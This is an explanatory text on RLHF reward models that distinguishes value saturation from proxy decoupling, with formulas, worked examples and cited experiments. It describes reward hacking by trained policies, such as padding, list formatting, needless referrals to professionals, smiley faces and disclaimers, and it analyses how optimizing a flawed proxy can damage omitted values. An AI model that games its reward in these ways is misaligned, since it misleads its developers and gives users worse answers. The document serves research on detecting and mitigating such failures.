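# How to tell saturating value from a decoupled signal in learned reward models

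## What a learned reward is and two ways it can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can say which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher numerical scores to the responses people chose. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses score highly.

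A reward model's score, or proxy reward, stands in for the true value of a response, meaning how good it really is for the people it should serve. Developers care about true value, but nobody can observe it directly, so they train for a higher proxy reward and hope that true value rises with it. For a while it usually does. Later, the proxy reward may keep climbing after independent measures of quality have levelled off, which has two possible explanations. The remaining improvements may be real but worth very little to anyone (saturation), or the score may be rising for reasons unrelated to quality (decoupling). These names are used for convenience, since the literature has no settled terms for the two cases.

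### How comparisons become scores

Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one the annotator chose. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Write r(y) for the number it gives to response y. The standard link between such numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which puts the probability that y wins against y′ at

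P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, y has even odds of winning. A one-point lead gives it about a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a 4.6-point lead 99%. To fit the model, developers choose the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

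The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so comparison data cannot favour the old scores over the new ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that one can add any function of the prompt to the reward without changing these probabilities. So a score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better.

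Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that a shift of this kind never changes which response to a single prompt scores highest, but it can change which responses survive when developers filter a whole dataset by score. The shifts in real reward models evidently carry some information about absolute quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, and then kept the top 30% of a pool of rated responses, the mean helpfulness of the kept responses fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The Bradley-Terry objective doesn't guarantee that scores will carry this information, though, so the safe quantity for tracking a training run is the change in average score on a fixed set of prompts since the run began.

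The difference in reward between two responses measures how reliably annotators would choose one over the other, not how much better off it leaves the reader. If two answers differ only in one misspelt word, and 99 annotators in 100 choose the clean version, the model will fit a gap of 4.6 points. It would fit the same gap between a correct answer and a useless one that 99 in 100 reject.

### Two ways of pushing the score up

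In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. With no restraint the policy can drift into text quite unlike anything the annotators compared, where the scores may mean little. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 therefore include a penalty for drifting, according to Lambert. The policy π maximizes

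average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before this optimization, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The KL divergence measures the move. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and it is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability. Suppose the new policy drops half of the reference policy's responses, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest. The ratio is then 2 for everything it writes, and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sets the same trade-off up as a budget, with the policy maximizing proxy reward subject to a cap on the divergence.

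Best-of-n is simpler. One draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The parameters of the model do not change, but the procedure as a whole still produces responses from a new distribution, and that distribution has a KL divergence of its own:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose we rank all possible responses by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in the ranking, so that draws from the reference policy spread evenly over u. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over the best draws gives the formula. The result is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16, 4.5 for n = 256 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so at large n each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. These figures don't depend on the quality of the reward model, and choosing the alphabetically last of n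 distinct responses would give the same ones.

The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers had treated it as exact for years. It is close to the true value when each response is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat, as is normal for long answers. It is a poor estimate for very short ones. For example, a model that can only answer with one of two equally likely words never moves further than log 2 from its reference policy, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit.

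A given KL divergence also means different things under the two methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve a model and to make it worse. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across the two methods.

### Standing in for true value

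Testing whether true value follows the proxy reward would ideally involve human judgments at every stage of optimization, but these are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the true value. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

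The models in that study belong to the GPT-3 generation, but the design is still used. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of two gold reward models with 8 billion parameters each, and checks it against language-model judges from an unrelated family. The judges agreed with the average on 85% to 86% of a calibration set.

A gold reward is still a learned score. It may share some of the proxy's errors, in which case the experiment will not detect all of the damage. If it is also a Bradley-Terry score, as in both of these studies, it can keep rising because of improvements that annotators would notice but readers would not care about. A plateau in the gold reward is good evidence that something has stopped improving, but a rise is weaker evidence that people are still benefiting.

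### Splitting the score

Write the proxy reward of a response as

S = q + h,

where q comes from features that bear on quality, such as correctness and coverage of what the user asked, and h comes from features that do not, such as a confident tone or a closing summary of a three-sentence answer. Published work contains close relatives of this split. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two outputs that add up to the full reward. They trained one output to follow response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. *IR³* (2026) divides a learned reward into a clean component and a hacking component.

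We can't read q and h separately from an ordinary reward model, and the same surface feature can contribute to both. The split is a way of reasoning about a score. It becomes useful once we define true value as a function V = v(q) that rises with q but flattens out as q grows.

Saturation occurs when S rises because q rises, but v has become nearly flat. The policy is improving in the respects that matter and the reward model scores the improvement correctly, but the reader gains almost nothing. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues describe this as diminishing utility. In their example of three responses, the Bradley-Terry reward rises by the same amount from the first to the second as from the second to the third, but the first step makes a large difference to the reader and the second only a marginal one.

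In decoupling, S rises through h. v may still be steep, so better answers would be worth having, but the policy is not producing them. Most of the literature treats this as reward hacking or as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the features behind h also do harm, true value falls as the proxy reward rises, which is overoptimization in the strict sense.

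Answer length can illustrate both failures. Suppose someone asks why their bread did not rise. A one-line reply that blames the yeast helps a little, and a paragraph that lists the likely causes and explains how to tell them apart helps a great deal. A page that also covers how different flours behave at different temperatures is more thorough, and an annotator comparing the two might well choose it, but the value has saturated because the paragraph already gave the baker what they needed. Now suppose the paragraph grows to a page because it restates the question, announces what it will explain, repeats the causes in a bulleted list and ends with encouragement. If the score still rises, the signal has decoupled from value, because the added text teaches no reader anything new. A plot of average length against proxy reward would look the same in both cases.

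Chen and colleagues called verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice, which was fair in 2024, but reward models have since become less uniform. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer and two versions of a correct one, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older model picked the correct answer far more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward length, picked it more often when it was short, and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Padding can therefore be part of h, but each reward model has to be tested to find out whether it is.

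### Why a flat curve fits both

Consider a short stretch of training over which S goes up by one unit, and let s be the share of that unit that came through q. If the features in h do neither good nor harm, the gain in true value is approximately

v′(q) × s,

where v′(q) is the slope of v at the current level of quality. Saturation makes the first factor small and decoupling makes the second small. An experimenter who plots true value against proxy reward sees only the product. A curve that has gone flat is compatible with a policy that is still getting better at a task where better no longer matters, and equally with one that stopped getting better some time ago. The two factors can also shrink together. With a slope of 0.3 and a share of 0.3, a unit of proxy reward yields 0.09 units of true value, and the curve looks all but flat although neither problem on its own would have made it so.

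Accounts of overoptimization tend to overlook this distinction. A figure in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the learned reward continuing to rise while true preference "eventually saturates or decreases", and the book attributes both outcomes to optimizing too hard against an imperfect proxy.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* shows this ambiguity in data. Wang, Du and colleagues trained small policies from two open model families, Qwen and Llama, against proxies from the same families. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level while the proxy reward kept rising. The researchers call the part of the proxy gain not matched by gold reward "rent". By the end of training, rent made up 41% to 66% of the proxy gain, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. But rent is the difference between two scores, so it counts gains in q that earn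 little gold reward the same way as gains in h.

By a correlational estimate, length accounted for 14% to 30% of the unbacked gain, and even this part can be interpreted in more than one way. Gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell for the Llama policies, so the researchers conjecture that the Llama policies pad their answers while the Qwen policies elaborate. They also attribute the Llama policies' higher rent to a weaker starting model that left less real quality to gain. If they are right on both counts, the experiment contains both kinds of longer answers, and total rent does not distinguish between them.

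When a run has saturated, the reward model still ranks responses correctly, so it makes sense to stop training or switch to prompts where the answers are still poor. When the reward has decoupled, the reward model needs repair, for instance with new comparisons between the policy's current responses. More training against the old reward model will mostly increase h.

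## When a higher reward brings little further value

The scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model give no sign that value has saturated, because they lie on a scale that never levels off. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference between two scores gives

r(y) − r(y′) = log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that y beats y′. The right-hand side is the log-odds of winning, which grows without limit as p approaches 1. A response that beats a given rival 90% of the time leads it by 2.2 points. At 99% the lead is 4.6 points, at 99.9% it is 6.9, and at 99.99% it is 9.2. Going from 90% to 99% changes the winner of 9 comparisons in 100, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% changes the winner of 9 in 10,000. Each step adds about the same 2.3 points to the reward.

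The scores can still reasonably be treated as values if annotators perceive the value of every response with random errors of the same typical size. Annotators will then choose the better response more reliably when the difference in value is larger, and the log-odds of their choices will recover value up to a change of scale. The misspelt word in the earlier example breaks that assumption, because it is very easy to see but makes only a tiny difference in value.

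*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that data recording only which response is better cannot always identify the best policy. Two users may agree about the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method must return the same policy for both. If the model cannot give the best response to every prompt, that policy will be wrong for at least one of them. Data on how much people would pay for the better response remove the ambiguity, because they determine the reward up to a shift and a change of scale. Most preference datasets do not include such data.

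### Deriving a reward that levels off

Wang and colleagues (2024), whose example of diminishing utility appears above, asked what function of the score a developer should maximize. Every increasing function ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order, so the ranking can't determine which function to use. They instead stated a goal for training and derived the function from it.

The goal is a model that writes what the reference policy would write if we could keep only its good responses. Fix a prompt, and let P(good | y) be the probability that people would judge response y to be good. Bayes' rule then gives the target:

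π_target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(good | y)^(1/β).

Bayes' rule alone gives the formula with β = 1. The exponent lets the developer adjust how strongly the target favours responses that are likely to be good.

The next step is to find out what training actually produces. Let u(y) be the quantity that the policy maximizes, with the usual penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best possible policy is

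π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β).

Expanding the KL divergence in the training objective and collecting the logarithms gives a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the reference policy reweighted toward responses with high u. The objective is therefore largest when π equals π*.

The two formulas agree if exp(u(y)/β) equals P(good | y)^(1/β), which means that u(y) must be log P(good | y). It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response, whose score we can write as r_ref. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref), and so

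u(y) = log sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref).

Subtracting r_ref also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which comparison data don't determine. This constant doesn't matter when a policy maximizes the raw score, but it would change the result of any nonlinear function of the score.

The slope of u with respect to the score is 1 − sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref), which is the probability that the response loses to the reference. This slope is about 0.95 when the response scores 3 points below the reference, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and about 0.05 when the response scores 3 points above. The transformed reward is therefore nearly linear in the score for poor responses, and it never exceeds zero.

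Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. If the reference is already a good answer, few readers would notice any difference between the two responses. With β = 1 and raw scores, training still multiplies the relative probability of the better response by the ratio of the odds, (0.999/0.001)/(0.99/0.01), or about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is the ratio of the probabilities, 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

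Smaller values of β widen the contrast. Setting β = 0.1 raises both factors to the tenth power, to about 11 billion for raw scores and 1.09 for transformed ones. No real training run reaches an optimum that extreme, but raw scores push the policy toward it. Wang and colleagues used β between roughly 0.09 and 0.29 in their own runs on raw helpfulness scores.

### What the transformation did in training

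The experiments used models that were small even for 2024. The data were two sets of human comparisons released by Anthropic, 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. Half of each set trained a 220-million-parameter reward model, and the other half supplied prompts for reinforcement learning. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, after supervised training on the preferred responses from the helpfulness data.

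Wang and colleagues set the reference score differently for the two tasks. For harmlessness, they used the scores of variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores, which is good but within the model's reach.

They measured win rates in two ways. The first used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and counted a response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The second used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare each response with one from the starting model, presented the pair in both orders, and took a majority vote over repeated answers. Training on the transformed reward gave higher win rates than training on the raw one by both measures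 and at every KL divergence tested.

The first judge's criterion for helpfulness uses the same percentile as the training target, which favours the transformed reward, although Wang and colleagues say that other percentiles gave consistent results. The first judge was also trained on comparisons from the same annotators as the proxy, so the two may share mistakes. The PaLM 2 judge's agreement is stronger evidence because that judge used neither the threshold nor the comparisons.

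An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the method separately. Subtracting the reference score alone did not change performance, as theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made performance worse than using raw scores. Without the subtraction, the reference is effectively zero for every prompt. Where zero is too low, the reward levels off while the answers are still poor, and where it is too high, the function is almost a straight line and has little effect.

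Wang and colleagues claim that the method reduces both underfitting, where some prompts never improve, and reward hacking. The underfitting claim concerns saturation. They compared policies at roughly equal KL divergence and found fewer very low-scoring responses after training on the transformed reward. A policy gains less reward from improving answers that already beat the reference, so more of the change that the KL penalty allows goes to prompts with bad answers. The transformed runs also needed a smaller β to reach the same KL divergence, which fits this account because the policy stops changing once the reward has levelled off.

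Two shortcuts provide the evidence on decoupling. Models trained on raw helpfulness scores formatted more and more of their answers as lists. Those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told the user to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, and at high KL divergence they gave similar replies to quite different questions. Both shortcuts were much less common after training on transformed rewards. The proxy and the larger reward model also disagreed less, especially about responses with very high scores.

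The derivation does not guarantee this second benefit, because it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts which response people would prefer, meaning that the signal has not decoupled. The transformation does not distinguish between points gained through quality (q) and points gained through irrelevant features (h). It reduces the incentive for both once a response scores well above the reference, so it helps against shortcuts that raise already good scores. But it still rewards using a list format if that lifts a bad answer from 3 points below the reference to level with it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the log-sigmoid did far better than unshaped rewards but failed to stop the decline in win rate, and did worse than a plain sigmoid.

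### Several rewards at once

Diminishing value matters more when a response has to satisfy several requirements, because a developer must then decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. Developers usually combine the scores in a weighted sum. Suppose response A beats the reference on helpfulness with probability 0.9 and on harmlessness with probability 0.9, while response B has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their log-odds have exactly the same sum, about 4.4, so raw addition rates a response that is probably good in both respects no higher than one that is more likely than not to fail in one of them.

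Adding the transformed rewards gives a different answer. A sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of the product of those probabilities. If the judgments are independent for a given response, this product is the probability that the response is good on every count. It is 0.81 for A and about 0.45 for B, so with β = 1 training favours A by a factor of 1.8. Wang and colleagues describe this sum as a logical AND. The judgments are probably not quite independent, since an annotator who dislikes refusals may mark the same refusal down for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

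They tested the sum with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n for n up to 191. To win, a response had to exceed the starting model's median on both properties. Best-of-n is a useful check because an increasing transformation of a single reward cannot change which response it selects. Transforming two rewards before summing them did change the selection, and improved it. The improvement also appeared in reinforcement learning at low KL divergence, where reward hacking is slight, so most of it must come from better trade-offs between the two properties. At high KL divergence, the advantage over raw sums grew as the policies trained on raw sums began to exploit the reward models.

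Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took the shape of the function from economics. The Inada conditions are assumptions about the utility of consuming a good such as bread. More bread is always better, each further piece adds less than the one before, the gain from another piece tends to zero as bread becomes plentiful, and it grows without limit as bread runs out. Their transformation sets a threshold τ for an acceptable score and treats the two sides differently:

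- Above τ, the reward is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−g) − 1)/(1 − g), or log(r − τ + 1) when g = 1. A larger g makes it flatten sooner.
- At or below τ, the reward is b × (r − τ), where b sets the penalty for each missing point.

With τ = 0, g = 1 and b = 2, a score of 3 becomes 1.4, a score of 9 becomes 2.3 and a score of −3 becomes −6. Unlike the log-sigmoid, this function has no upper limit when g is 1, although it grows very slowly. It also does not satisfy the last Inada condition, since its slope below the threshold is constant.

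They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on the same Anthropic data and transformed only the harmlessness reward. A larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. The transformed version won 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, excluding ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The policy trained on the plain sum had learned to add smiley faces, "I hope this helps!" and disclaimers that it was not a doctor, even when the question was about hot dog toppings.

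The ablation suggests that diminishing returns explain little of the improvement. Maura-Rivero and colleagues scored each version by its preference rate against the plain sum, counting a tie as half a win. Removing the curve above the threshold lowered the rate for harmlessness from 0.61 to 0.57 and raised the rate for helpfulness from 0.52 to 0.59. Removing the extra penalty below the threshold was far more damaging, as helpfulness fell to 0.27 and the model began to evade questions. Even without the curve, a point gained below the threshold counts twice as much as one gained above it, and this difference seems to account for most of the improvement. The experiment covered one small model, and the researchers report some sensitivity to the settings.

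### Why diminishing value makes balance important

Stuart Armstrong gives a more general argument about the shape of value in *When Goodharting is optimal*. A robot can move between two squares. One possible reward function rewards each turn spent on the left square, the other rewards each turn on the right, and the robot thinks the left one is more likely to be correct. With linear rewards, its best policy is to stay on the left forever. Before anyone knew which function was more probable, an advocate of either would have accepted this policy because moving back and forth wastes turns, even though it looks like a textbook case of optimizing a proxy too hard.

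Armstrong shows that if returns diminish even slightly, the robot will instead keep returning to both squares. Suppose it has 100 turns to divide, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and n turns on the right kind of square are worth log(1 + n). Ignoring travel time, the best division is about 60 turns to 40, whereas with linear returns it would be 100 to 0. Armstrong infers that people fear the extreme results of optimization partly because they implicitly know that their values have diminishing returns, so that twice as much friendship, for example, does not make up for a world with no fun.

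The argument helps only if the correct reward function is among the candidates and has a reasonable probability. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to meet. A commenter on the post added that how quickly returns diminish may be hard to learn, and that a wrong rate would bring back milder versions of the same problem.

### When the reward leaves something out

The condition fails if the reward omits something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together, and the optimizer receives a proxy that counts only some of them.

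Their main example is a system that recommends online content. True value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to no more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that each of these starts at 1 and each of the omitted attributes at 7, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the optimizer treats the members of each pair alike:

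| Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In this example, true value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Each unit of proxy reward still adds a full unit of true value directly through the rewarded attributes. True value falls because each further unit takes more away from diversity and well-being than the one before.

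Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce one a little, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and obtain a higher proxy reward. They also proved that, under a further condition, true value can fall below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In one case that satisfies the condition, the value gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. This can happen because value saturates, so more of the attribute adds little, or because the attribute takes more and more resources to produce, as in the table.

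A medical answer has room for 100 words, divided between explanation, which the reward model scores, and warnings, which it ignores. Each part contributes the square root of its word count to the answer's true value, so the best division is 50 words each, for a total of 14.1. If the answer already has 90 words of explanation, replacing the remaining 10 words of warnings with more explanation adds only 0.5 through the explanation, whose value is saturating, and removes 3.2 through the warnings. The reward model correctly scores the explanation higher, but the answer as a whole is worse.

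This case is decoupling, even though saturation contributes to it. When value only saturates, it can flatten but not fall, since v rises with q. Here the earlier approximation for the gain in true value, v′(q) × s, needs another term for the loss from the omitted attributes. Saturation makes the first term small, so the loss exceeds it sooner. Near the peak the two roughly cancel, and the curve of true value looks like an ordinary plateau. Flattening the reward would not be enough to fix this, because the result about omitted attributes holds for any continuous proxy that increases with the rewarded ones. A log-sigmoid of the same score has its maximum in the same place. With a KL penalty the policy would probably stop sooner, but the warnings would still add nothing to the reward.

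Critics have mostly questioned how far the model applies. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recommended the paper on balance but noted doubts about its relevance to real settings and the transparency of its conditions. Neth gives the most detailed recent criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization*, arguing that the main condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

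The condition is too weak because the harm also depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 2 of each, optimization raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to its minimum of zero, so the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. Starting from 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, yet the condition holds in both cases. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower limit, such as the probability of beating a fixed rival, which cannot go below zero. Optimizing a proxy can damage that kind of value too.

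Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy to its limit must leave people worse off than doing nothing. The medical answer would meet the condition if it began with some warnings and no explanation, however good, could make up for removing them all. Rescaling total value does not affect the condition as long as the order of outcomes is preserved, even if the rescaling makes total value level off. The condition depends on how the attributes trade off against one another, which is further reason not to class the failure as saturation. Neth acknowledges that the result concerns only the long run, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a particular training run will go that far.

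The remedy in the original model is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that value reaches its maximum if people regularly replace the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently give the most and the least value per unit of resources, while everything else stays fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and that people use proxies because they can't. A more modest version is to stop when things seem to be getting worse, build a better proxy and start again. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to get.

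Adding the missing attribute may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but weigh them wrongly. In some states, no attribute can rise without another falling. If people regard even one of these states as very bad, some proxy of this kind will lead a powerful optimizer to it. In the paper's example, an agent running a restaurant has learned to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but still sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

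The size of the loss depends on the available trade-offs. Suppose true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. If a and b must add up to 100, maximizing the proxy gives b = 100 and loses half of the achievable true value. If their squares must add up to 100, maximizing the proxy gives a mixture of the two and loses only a fifth. Cross and colleagues proved that bad proxies exist but did not estimate how often training would produce one. They expect that most natural proxies that meet a strict accuracy test would be well aligned.

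## When the reward and the value come apart

A reward model can mislead training even if it leaves nothing out, because its scores contain errors and optimization favours the responses it overrates. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines each in one sentence.

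Regressional Goodhart results from an imperfect correlation between the reward and the value. Suppose hurried annotators sometimes chose the worse response, so the reward model scores some responses a little too high and others a little too low. The highest-scoring of 100 responses is then probably good, but the model probably overrates it.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy follows value over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Answers that cite two sources may be better on average than answers that cite none, and a reward model can learn this correctly. A policy trained against that reward model may then cite a source for every clause, far more than in any answer the annotators compared.

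Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the value are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the value. For example, experts use technical terms, so answers that contain them are more often right. A policy that learns to add these terms gets a higher score without gaining expertise.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the proxy. A policy comes close to this when it has partial information about how it is graded and writes whatever it predicts will score well.

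According to *Embedded Agency*, the regressional form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

### Noise as a discount

Let X be the true value of a response and Z the error in its score, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. These play the parts of q and h in the earlier split, with v a straight line so that nothing saturates. Suppose that X and Z are independent across the reference policy's responses, and that both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero. The expected true value of a response that scores s is then

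E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If X and Z have equal variance, then by symmetry each accounts on average for half of any score. A response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. Expected true value rises half as fast as the reward, but it never levels off or falls.

Noise of this kind therefore lowers the true value we should expect from a high score, but the score remains informative. If every response has the same amount of noise, the highest-scoring response is still the best choice. That can change when the reward model is noisier about some responses than others. For example, with Var(X) = 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected true value of 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 2.4.

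A low correlation between score and true value among the best-scoring responses is poor evidence of decoupling. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all responses, 0.30 among the top-scoring 1% and 0.25 among the top 0.1%. Yet the average true value of these two top groups is 1.9 and 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the stricter selection is still better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation in this case goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly.

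Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on true value. If the two have covariance c and remain jointly normal, the slope becomes

(Var(X) + c)/(Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

The slope's numerator is the covariance between true value and score under the reference policy. If that covariance is positive, the slope is positive at every score. A jointly normal model can therefore describe a reward that overstates gains in true value by a constant factor, but not one that tracks true value at low scores and stops tracking it at high scores.

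### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions make large errors extremely rare. A score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error are both standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely as the uneven one. If both densities instead fall off as (1 + |x|)^(−4), the uneven split is about 115 times as likely as the even one. Very high scores then come from one extreme component, which will usually be the error if errors have the heavier tail.

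A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that what a KL penalty can achieve depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. If it is, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

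One such policy raises the total probability of all responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t and scales down the rest. Since each of these responses scores more than t, together they add at least about c to the average reward. If their original total probability was p, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log((c/t)/p).

Suppose c = 5 and p = 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The required KL divergence is about 0.07 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.0001 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, p = e^(−t), the same gain requires about 5 nats at either threshold.

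At t = 1,000, the heavy-tailed policy differs from the reference policy in only one response in 200. The average true value therefore hardly changes if true value is light-tailed, and as the KL divergence goes to zero, it ends no higher than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy need not be worse than before.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast, under slightly stricter conditions, when they modelled optimization as keeping only responses above a score threshold, so the contrast is not specific to the KL penalty.

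The heavy-tail theorem proves that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together, which could still let true value rise. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Under a cap, a policy can gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up ordinary quality to do so.

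The researchers then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts sampled from the chat model Llama 7B. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens were too. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but Llama would write it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Best-of-n would need well over a million samples to reach the same divergence.

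This is reasonable evidence that these two models had light-tailed scores, which suggest light-tailed errors. But the models are small by current standards, and a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

### A plateau with room left to improve

Decoupling can also stop true value from rising without making it fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study responses whose true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5 before optimization. The table gives the expected true value of a response at four scores, for two kinds of error they analyse and, for comparison, normally distributed error.

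| Proxy reward | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 0.5 | Power-law error, density falling as x^(−3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

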